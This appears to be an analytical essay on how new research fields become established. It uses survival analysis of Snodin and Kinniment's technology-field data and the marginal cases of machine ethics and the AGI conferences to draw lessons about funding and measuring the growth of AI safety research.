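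People go wrong when they forget that a success rate measured among successful fields applies only if a field succeeds. Suppose that five of the 10 successes among the 100 communities become established within 15 years. A field that eventually succeeds has a 50 percent chance of being established within 15 years, but a new community has a 5 percent chance.

The mistake grows as a community ages. After 15 years, 95 communities are still waiting or have given up, and five of them will eventually succeed. If an observer can't tell these groups apart, each one's chance of success has fallen from 10 percent to about 5. Someone who treats 15 years as the normal waiting time would instead believe in year 14 that success was almost due. Correcting this mistake with real data requires including the unestablished fields when calculating waiting times.

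Studies of successes have another legitimate use. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting possible causes to test on a broader sample. The history of quantum computing shows how a theoretical result can attract public money, but not how often that happens.

### Which failures are comparable?

The founders of a new field may object that most failed communities were nothing like theirs. They might argue that a serious group with a working demonstration shouldn't be judged by the success rate of all groups that have held a workshop.

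This is an instance of the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of success can differ between them. In 2005 machine ethics was an AAAI symposium topic, a subject shared by philosophers and engineers, and a project with a public grant. Each description suggests a different set of precedents, and the data don't show which set is right. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not just those that define it as a frequency. He concluded that conditional probabilities, the chances of one thing given another, are fundamental.

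A forecaster therefore needs to state the reference class along with the success rate. Suppose that 20 of the 100 communities had a working demonstration at their first workshop, that six of these became established, and that four of the other 80 did. The success rate is then 30 percent with a demonstration and 5 percent without one. The founders were right that 10 percent was too low for them, but 14 of the 20 communities most like theirs still failed.

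A narrower reference class can improve a forecast, as long as it includes the fields that failed and is defined by something people could observe at the start, such as a working demonstration. "Had a promising idea" is probably not a suitable criterion, because people are likely to decide which ideas were promising after learning which fields succeeded. Narrowing also leaves fewer cases, and a class narrow enough to fit a new field perfectly would contain only that field. A rate based on 20 cases is less certain than one based on 100.

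### Famous failures

Adding some well-known disappointments to the list would still leave it biased, because these are a selected group as well. The AGI conference series is well known as a marginal community partly because it kept meeting. Cryonics and Drexler's assemblers attracted unusual publicity and hostility. A forecaster who relied on such cases might conclude that failed fields usually last for decades and provoke the scientific establishment, when most may stop meeting after a year or two.

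Suppose 90 communities start every year and none ever becomes established. Eighty last two years and ten last twenty. At any given time, 80 × 2 = 160 short-lived communities and 10 × 20 = 200 long-lived ones are still meeting. The long-lived communities make up 11 percent of those that start but 56 percent of those an observer can find in a given year. They also have more time to publish proceedings and attract historians, so their share of the written record is probably larger still.

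Machine ethics and AGI research are both long-lived, so we can't tell from their histories how many other communities gave up after the first workshop.

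## Recalculating the waiting time with unestablished fields included

Nobody has a full list of the research communities that held a first workshop, but including even a few unestablished fields changes an estimate of how long fields take to succeed. Two of Snodin and Kinniment's ten technology fields had not become established, which is enough to show how the correction works.

The eight established fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years to become established, counting from their origin, the year someone first deliberately worked on the technology. The fastest was genetic circuits, the design of gene networks that control a cell, and the slowest was cultured meat. The unestablished fields are atomically precise manufacturing and the SENS programme against ageing. By about 2021, one was 31 years past its origin and the other 40.

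The waits for the eight successful fields total 188 years, an average of 23.5 years. Including the two unestablished fields, as if their waits of 31 and 40 years were complete, would raise the average to 259/10 = 25.9 years. That is still too low, because neither wait had ended.

### The Kaplan-Meier calculation

Medical researchers often face the same problem. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* (Bland 1998) describes a study that recruits patients over two years. A patient who joined near the end may still be alive after a year of follow-up, while one who joined at the start may have died after two years. The patient who joined late is called a censored case, and leaving out such patients would discard the fact that they survived for at least a year.

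The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses this information. For each year in which a field became established, it counts the fields "at risk", meaning those not yet established and still under observation just before that happened. It then calculates the share of them that remained unestablished. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of all fields still unestablished.

| Years since origin | Fields at risk | Became established | Share that went on waiting | Share of all fields still waiting |
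|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In year 16, for example, nine fields were at risk and two became established, so the estimated share still waiting fell from 0.9 to 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7. The unestablished fields count as at risk until observation of them ends, at 31 and 40 years. Removing them then doesn't lower the share still waiting, but it leaves only cultured meat at risk in year 63, so the share fell from 0.3 to zero when cultured meat became established.

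To find the average wait, multiply each share by the number of years it lasted and add up the results:

5 × 1 + 11 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.5 + 37 × 0.3 = 31.4 years

Snodin reports this as 31 years, about eight years more than the average for the successes alone. A simpler calculation gives the same number by assuming that both unestablished fields become established in year 63, as cultured meat did. The ten waits then add up to 188 + 63 + 63 = 314 years, an average of 31.4. The two methods agree because the estimator's only evidence about what happens after year 40 comes from cultured meat.

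The average therefore depends heavily on individual waits. If cultured meat had taken 80 years, the average would be 36.5 years, and if either unestablished field never succeeds, there is no true average. The median is safer. The fifth and sixth shortest of the ten waits are 19 and 26 years, so the median is 22.5 years, compared with 18 for the successes alone. Both unestablished fields had already waited more than 26 years, so the median stays the same however long they eventually take.

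Snodin also reports a 10 percent probability of establishment by year 5 and a 90 percent probability by year 63, although the table shows every field established by year 63. This is probably because the share jumps from 70 to 100 percent that year, making it the first year in which the share reaches at least 90 percent. Snodin warns against taking this part of the curve at face value, since a field could take more than 65 years.

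### What the two unestablished fields change

The comparisons from here on are new calculations from Snodin and Kinniment's data. Among the successes alone, seven of eight fields, or 87.5 percent, became established by year 26. Among all ten fields, the share is 70 percent. Because no field was censored before year 26, this share is simply seven out of ten and can be calculated without the estimator. Even if the ten fields were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 70 percent figure would run from about 35 to 93 percent, which includes 87.5.

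The correction is larger for a field that has already waited a long time. Three of the eight successful fields were still unestablished after 20 years, and two of those became established in year 26. Based on the successes alone, the chance of becoming established within those six years is 67 percent. With the unestablished fields included, five fields had waited 20 years, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

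The two unestablished fields are now about five years older than when Snodin published the figures. If neither has become established since, their waits are about 36 and 45 years. The longer waits change none of the results, because no field in the sample became established between years 26 and 63.

### Adding machine ethics and the AGI series

Both AI communities are still marginal, machine ethics nearly 21 years after its first symposium and the AGI series 18 years after its first full conference. One way to add them is as censored cases. The estimator then starts with 12 fields. The AGI series leaves the count after year 18 and machine ethics after year 21, so the share still waiting after year 26 is:

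11/12 × 9/11 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 3/5 = 0.34

About 66 percent of fields would then be established by year 26. If we instead assume that neither community will ever become established, both stay in the count permanently and the share is 7/12, or 58 percent.

Two extra cases may be too few, since many more communities probably stalled and left little record. With ten, five as old as machine ethics and five as old as the AGI series, the share would fall to 56 percent if they count as censored and to 35 percent if none will ever become established.

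| Sample | Treatment of the added communities | Median wait | Established by year 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight successes | None added | 18 years | 87.5% |
| All ten fields | None added | 22.5 years | 70% |
| Ten fields, machine ethics and AGI | Censored | 26 years | 66% |
| Ten fields, machine ethics and AGI | Never established | 26 years | 58% |
| Ten fields and five communities of each age | Censored | 26 years | 56% |
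| Ten fields and five communities of each age | Never established | More than 26 years | 35% |

Every sample that includes unestablished fields has a longer median wait and a smaller share of established fields than the list of successes. How much these figures change depends heavily on how many unestablished fields there are and what eventually happens to them.

The comparison also depends on the choice of year 26, when two fields became established. At year 25, the share established is 62.5 percent for the successes and 50 percent for all ten fields. With the ten extra communities included, it is 27 percent if they are treated as censored and 25 percent if they are treated as never becoming established, so the two treatments give almost the same result. An error of one year in either field's dates could therefore change the comparison considerably.

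### Why the two treatments differ

*Kaplan-Meier Estimator*, a set of course notes, calls independent censoring the method's most important assumption. Here, this means that a field we stop observing at a certain age must have the same prospects as the others still waiting at that age. The assumption is reasonable in Bland's example, where the late joiner has a short follow-up only because of their recruitment date, which may have nothing to do with their health.

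The assumption gives the two AI communities surprisingly good odds. When machine ethics leaves the count at 21 years, five other fields are still unestablished, and two of them become established in year 26. The calculation therefore gives machine ethics a 40 percent chance of becoming established by its own 26th year, 2031. For the AGI series, the same method gives 1 − 6/7 × 3/5, or 49 percent, by 2034. Adding these two chances, which total 0.89, to the seven observed successes and dividing by 12 gives the 66 percent.

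Few people who know either community would accept those odds, although the recent rise in submissions to the AGI conferences makes 49 percent less far-fetched than it would have been in 2019. Both communities are in the calculation because they are known to be marginal, so their censoring is informative, meaning that we know something about their prospects besides their age.

Assuming that neither will ever succeed goes too far in the other direction, since RNA vaccine research looked like a dead end for about a decade before it recovered. But the figure at year 26 only requires that machine ethics remain unestablished through 2031 and the AGI series through 2034.

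The share of these 12 fields established by their 26th year will be 58 percent if neither AI community is established by then, and 75 percent if both are. With ten added communities instead of two, the range would be 35 to 85 percent. More arithmetic can't narrow these ranges because they depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### A model with fields that never succeed

A better model would allow for both slow fields and fields that never become established. Let *p* be the share that never will, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of the others still waiting after *t* years. The share of all fields still waiting is then:

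*p* + (1 − *p*) × *S*(*t*)

Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because patients who never relapse count as cured. As time passes, *S*(*t*) falls towards zero and the whole expression levels off at *p*. With enough cases and long enough observation, a researcher could estimate *p* from the height where the curve flattens.

Ten cases are too few to tell whether some fields never succeed or only take a long time. Suppose that every field eventually succeeds, but 30 percent take more than 40 years. Now suppose instead that 20 percent never succeed and the rest have the same waiting times as the eight successes, so one in eight of them takes more than 40 years. The share still waiting at year 40 is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3, the same as in the first case. Both cases match the table equally well at every age up to 40 years.

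The two versions differ only in later years, when every field eventually becomes established in one but a fifth remain unestablished in the other. Only cultured meat provides any information about fields older than 40 years, and its success in year 63 is possible under both versions. Telling them apart would require many fields with more than 60 years of history, including unsuccessful ones.

A small sample would leave *p* uncertain even if we knew whether each field eventually became established. If two of ten randomly chosen fields never did, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* would run from about 3 to 56 percent. A funder might reasonably treat the two ends of that range as very different situations.

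Snodin and Kinniment's estimator treats the two unestablished fields as censored, but their *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* labels both "Never Established". The label probably means only that neither field had become established yet, since nobody can observe that a field never will.

### When the clock starts

The largest mismatch in the 12-field calculation is between starting dates. The ten technology fields start from the first deliberate work, but machine ethics starts from its first symposium and the AGI series from its first conference. Both communities had already done relevant work by 2000, when Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed their test for moral machines and Marcus Hutter defined AIXI.

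If both fields are dated from 2000, each has now gone 26 years without becoming established. Both would then count as at risk in year 26, and the share established by that year would be 7/12, or 58 percent, under either treatment. A defensible change of starting date would therefore remove the difference between the two treatments.

The clock could instead start at the first meeting for every field, which fits the question about workshops better. The dates are available for three of the successes:

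- AI took no time at all. Snodin and Kinniment date its establishment to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, where many of its researchers first met.
- Cultured meat took five years. Kinniment, in *Clean Meat*, a set of rough working notes, dates its first international conference to 2008, and the field became established in 2013.
- Quantum computing took 15 years, from the 1981 conference on the physics of computation to 1996.

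Machine ethics and the AGI series have already gone longer without becoming established than any of these fields did. That comparison makes them look worse than the origin-year figures do, but it includes only fields that succeeded, so it has the same bias as any other list of established fields. The verdict on AI also treats the workshop as the moment of success, so AI cannot count as independent evidence of how long success takes after a workshop.

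Even the origin years are open to dispute. Cultured meat's 63 years start in about 1950, when Willem van Eelen, a Dutch medical student, thought of growing muscle for food. According to Kinniment's notes, he tinkered with the idea on and off for decades and spent much of his time looking for funding. She wasn't sure whether he had published anything in the 1950s. A commenter on Snodin's report suspected that it counted from the first proposal for cultured meat but from some later point for genetic circuits. Snodin replied that the origin is the year someone starts working on a technology, not the year someone thinks of it, and that van Eelen had started work in the 1950s.

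*Making Sense of Making Meat*, a history of the field, dates the start of laboratory research on cultured meat to around 2000, with NASA-funded work at Touro College and an art project that grew tissue. Counting from then, the field took about 13 years to become established. This lowers the average wait for the eight established fields from 23.5 to about 17 years and raises the share of all ten fields established by year 26 from 70 to 80 percent.

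The change after year 26 is even larger. With no success in year 63, the estimated share still waiting stays at 20 percent instead of falling to zero. That leaves too little information to calculate an average wait, and the curve now seems to show that a fifth of fields never succeed. Both the average of 31 years and the apparent certainty of eventual success depend on whether one man's part-time experiments count as the start of a field.

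### Whether the verdicts are right

Dates of establishment are uncertain too. *Overview*, the project's guide to its data, says that choosing the milestone years required "the most subjective judgement". Kinniment was unsure about fusion power, for instance, and chose 1955 partly because it lies about halfway between the false reports of controlled fusion in 1951 and the declassification of research in 1958.

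The two researchers had wanted to replace such judgements with a numerical rule based on how many papers a field published each year. They gave up because searches returned many irrelevant papers and probably missed early ones, written before a field settled on its vocabulary. For cultured meat, their measure of early growth produced a date of 2006, seven years before the one they chose.

A field can also lose its standing after gaining it. Snodin and Kinniment followed AI only to its first "winter", a period of reduced funding and interest in the 1970s, and Snodin accepts that the field may not have been self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000. The Kaplan-Meier calculation uses only the date a field first became established. The wait until a field became permanently secure would be longer for AI, and perhaps for others.

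Whether atomically precise manufacturing counts as established depends on how broadly the field is defined. Open Philanthropy found that it receives "little explicit attention in academia", although possible enabling technologies such as DNA nanotechnology are active research fields. DNA nanotechnology is already one of the eight successes, so treating atomically precise manufacturing as established because of it would count one success twice. The AGI series raises a similar problem. AI is already in the sample as a success, and the AGI community sees itself as pursuing AI's original goal, so adding the series means counting part of a field separately from the whole.

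### Technology fields and AI subfields

Snodin and Kinniment chose what *Overview* calls "important, ambitious technologies", and a subfield of AI may behave differently. A machine ethicist needs a computer and a salary rather than the expensive machine a fusion researcher needs, so an AI subfield could become established sooner and with less money. But a subfield has many competitors for its discipline's conferences, jobs and grants, and mainstream researchers can take up its question without hiring its members, as happened with explainable AI. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

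Machine ethics might not even have qualified for the original sample, because it has no clear end-point comparable to a working fusion power plant.

The choice of technologies also affected the measured speed of success. Snodin and Kinniment gathered data on reusable spacecraft but sensibly left them out because most of the development happened outside universities. Engineers had tried to design such craft since the 1950s, but interest in landing rockets under their own power grew only in the late 2000s and 2010s. Counting reusable spacecraft as another slow field would have made the share established by year 26 7/11, or 64 percent.

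### Failures added by hand

The most serious weakness is that somebody has to decide which failures to add. With *k* extra communities that never become established, the share established by year 26 is 7/(10 + *k*), which is 58 percent with two added, 35 percent with ten and 20 percent with 25. An author could get almost any figure below 70 percent by adding enough of these communities, or a figure close to 100 percent by counting only famous successes.

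Adding only failures also biases the estimate against new fields, because the sample leaves out successes too. If five of the ten added communities had become established within 26 years, the share would be 12/20, or 60 percent, instead of 35 percent. Finding the right mixture requires a complete cohort, such as the 2005 AAAI symposia, but most of those outcomes are still unknown.

Snodin's warning against using the original estimates as forecasts applies even more strongly to versions with hand-picked additions. The direction of the correction is much more certain, because adding any field that is still unestablished after 26 years lowers the share established by then, even if that field succeeds later. A forecaster who has only a list of successes should therefore treat 87.5 percent as too high, but cannot learn from these ten fields how much to subtract.

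## What the marginal cases imply for building AI safety research

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that hoped to found an academic field of "Friendly AI" research, the study of how to make highly capable AI systems safe for people. He asked Ben Goertzel about the AGI conferences and then about how to build the new field. Later events are a rough check on Goertzel's answers, although nobody knows how far people acted on them.

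### Goertzel's advice and what followed

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Goertzel wondered whether some researchers were already working on Friendly AI under another name, or wanted to but feared ridicule. He thought the AGI community had started with such researchers, and that a Friendly AI community would be harder to build without them.

Alignment research certainly carried a stigma. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". But the stigma doesn't show that many researchers were secretly sympathetic. Most papers on the subject appeared after 2023, when language models had given many researchers a new reason to work on it, so these papers probably came from people who were newly interested rather than from sympathisers who had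 kept quiet.

Neither Goertzel nor Muehlhauser liked the name "Friendly AI". Goertzel leaned towards "beneficial" but admitted it wasn't catchy, and Muehlhauser disliked "Safe AI" even more. The field then grew under the name "AI safety". Goertzel had also been lukewarm about "AGI", which caught on too, so founders seem to be poor judges of which names will spread.

His best advice was about links to working fields. He warned that Friendly AI would not catch on if it looked like the preserve of philosophers and abstract mathematicians, and suggested building links with AGI research, neuroscience, cognitive psychology and computer security. He didn't mention machine learning, which turned out to matter most. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical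 worries into a technical agenda. It set out five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- stopping systems from earning rewards without doing the task;
- supervising systems when people can't check everything;
- letting systems explore safely;
- keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

A machine-learning researcher could work on any of these without accepting a theory about superintelligence. Three years later, safety researchers ran a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes bringing together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety as one of the workshop's main goals. The workshop's programme put fairness in the same category as reward hacking.

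Theory became a small part of the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of its research directions, classes 67 percent of the field's events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, but 6 percent in 2024–2026. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on what counts as an event, but the drop is too large to be an accident of classification.

Goertzel also recommended famous supporters and a popular book, and AI safety soon gained both. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Yet according to a 2026 count, only nine of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 were on AI safety, so neither the book nor the centre had quickly brought the subject into the main tracks.

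Goertzel thought MIRI had framed the problem too narrowly, as ensuring that the first self-improving machines would be friendly and stay that way. He preferred to aim more broadly at improving the odds that the world remains acceptable by human values as AI advances beyond human level. He also suggested working with organisations that had a reputation for being more inclusive than MIRI. AI safety research has since broadened, and most of its recent papers concern the language models people already use. Someone who cares mainly about MIRI's original question may think the field has been absorbed into wider AI research rather than succeeded.

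### What "often work" means

Goertzel's advice was mostly about how to present a field and whom to involve. Muehlhauser later looked at what funders could pay for, and found in 2017 that the usual methods "often work". This is consistent with the marginal cases, because those methods go well beyond meetings, to courses, professorships and research centres. The AGI community had meetings, a book and a journal, but little money for anything else. Its history, like that of machine ethics, is evidence that meetings and publications aren't enough by themselves, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a funder also pays for permanent jobs.

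The fuller programme can be cheap, as it was in bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The money supported full-time scholars, a library, a leading journal and graduate students, so people could make a career of bioethics.

His review also covers funders who noticed that their methods were failing. In the 1970s, American conservatives set up regional public-interest law firms, which depended on local businesses and mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits. In a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz advised donors to compete over ideas at universities and to stop favouring results that were easy to measure but ineffective, such as briefs filed in other people's court cases. By the 1990s, many conservative foundations had moved their money accordingly. Workshops are also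 a tempting measure of progress because they are easy to count, but they are a poor one.

There is still a case for keeping a marginal community alive. Twenty-six scholars met in 1938 to discuss what they came to call neoliberalism, and their successors kept meeting and developing the ideas for decades while most governments favoured other policies. When the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited those policies, the neoliberals had an alternative ready. Muehlhauser stresses that they were also lucky, and that their ideas suited big business and the rich, who helped to spread them. A strategy that can mean waiting decades is much less attractive to someone who expects the important decisions within a year or two.

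### From "how many years?" to "what chance by a given date?"

Someone who asks how long a new field takes to become established might hear that the median is 22.5 years, the figure for Snodin and Kinniment's ten technology fields with the unestablished ones included. A funder with a deadline needs to know the chance that the field will be established by then. The same ten fields give these rough answers for a field on which deliberate work starts at the end of 2026:

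| Deadline | Age of the field | Share of the ten fields established by that age |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 year | 0% |
| End of 2031 | 5 years | 10% |
| End of 2041 | 15 years | 10% |
| End of 2047 | 21 years | 50% |
| End of 2050 | 24 years | 50% |

The 10 percent figure at year five comes from one of the ten fields, genetic circuits, and a reader of the study questioned that field's starting date. If work on genetic circuits began even a year earlier, the figure would be zero. The ten fields aren't a random sample, but if they were treated as one, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from under 1 to about 45 percent.

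Forecasters disagree about which row of the table matters. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

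The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

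An invented example shows how much the deadline can matter. A funder values a new field at 100 points if it is established before the deadline and at nothing otherwise. The same money could fund a direct research project worth 20 points whenever the deadline falls. On the table's figures, the field's expected value is 0 points if the deadline is the end of 2027 and 50 if it is 2050. If the chance of the earlier deadline is *s*, the field's expected value is 50 × (1 − *s*), which is higher than the project's only if *s* is below 60 percent.

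If the AI Futures Project's 35–65 percent is taken as the chance of the early deadline, the field would be worth 32.5 points at 35 percent and 17.5 at 65 percent. The funder's choice would therefore depend on which member of one small team was right. The example understates the value of field-building, because even an unestablished field can produce useful work. But it also ignores the time a direct project needs, which matters a great deal if only a year is left.

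Forecasts can also change faster than a field can grow. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, the team made a much larger revision, mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

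The later dates also deserve caution. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He advises against any plan that needs more time than that, and equally against any plan that fails if progress takes longer. A funder could therefore pay for research that is useful within months and also support students and posts that will matter only if the slower forecasts are right.

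### Early signs of venues without standing

Funders who start a field need to know within a few years whether it is gaining standing. Academic posts and required courses come too late to show this, and attendance is misleading. According to an ICLR notice, safety meet-ups at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 drew 150–300 people each. The 2011 AGI conference had more than 200 registrations, so attendance would not have distinguished the AI safety community from the AGI community.

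The most useful early sign is whether people who attend the workshops go on to publish on the topic in main tracks. The organisers also need to count participants' papers from the years before the workshop. If 12 of 60 participants publish one in the three years afterwards, that is encouraging only if fewer than 12 did so in the three years before. Comparing the participants with similar applicants who didn't get a place would be better still.

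Builders can also look for early versions of the other signs of standing, such as new authors with no link to the organisers, outsiders who use the group's methods, and a second funder. It helps to decide in advance what result would change the plan, because a popular annual meeting always gives its organisers some reason to continue.

### AI safety by the same signs

By most of these signs, AI safety is no longer marginal. The 2026 count covered every paper accepted at ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. AI safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979). Most of the growth came after 2023. There were 101 AI safety papers that year and 370 in 2024.

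*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar rise across ten conferences, from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Both counts used DeepSeek language models to classify titles and abstracts, so they could contain the same errors. But when Silva reran samples through a model from another family, the decisions about which papers to keep as safety or ethics matched in 98 percent of cases.

How safety is defined affects the result more. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in both counts, and researchers would probably do some of it even if they had no concern about safety. Removing all of it from the three-conference count would lower safety's share for the whole period from 4.2 to 3.0 percent, which is still far from negligible.

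AI safety research has also attracted newcomers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available (16 percent) had such a link. The search probably missed some links, but most of the growth seems to come from outside the original community. Funding is a weaker point because philanthropic support is concentrated in one funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder appears in only 10.

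An established field can still contain marginal areas. The three-conference count includes only nine papers on control, which aims to prevent harm even from an AI system that works against its developers, and 27 on agent foundations, the abstract theory closest to MIRI's early work. Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 papers were on control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of this work appears outside conferences, so these figures understate how much of it exists. They still suggest that funders who want to build up one of these areas can't rely on the success of AI safety as a whole.

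Critics also describe the original community as insular. Transformer reports that many members share funders, homes and friends in a few cities, and publish on their own forums with little formal peer review. The publication discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism is unlikely to be hostile. In 2023 Krueger listed reasons people outside universities gave him for avoiding mainstream venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Marginal communities that review their own papers can become similarly isolated.

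Defenders reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers in general now read most important papers before any conference accepts them. That is a good reason to publish early, but researchers can still submit the paper for review afterwards.

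Another complaint is that AI safety research is insular towards neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations in their network stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The network contained only safety and ethics papers, so this figure measures the split between those two groups, not their distance from mainstream machine learning. Silva objects that safety research neglects harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions in its abstract. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* also criticises the focus on existential risk and calls for a "big tent" safety movement. A community can therefore gain respect among machine-learning researchers but still have little among people who study AI's effects on society.

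### Influence through companies

Academic standing may matter less for AI safety than it did for older fields. A few companies build the most capable systems, and a method that one of them adopts can affect millions of users before universities teach it, as happened with RLHF. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer, which puts such work beyond any university department. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, persuading the staff of those companies could matter more than gaining professorships.

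However, this kind of influence depends on the companies' interests. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Outsiders would have trouble correcting such a bias if they lacked the money, access or reputation to check the work.

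A company can also drop a line of research when its priorities change. Google DeepMind, for example, has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. Researchers with their own grants and university posts could continue that work, at least on the models they can obtain.
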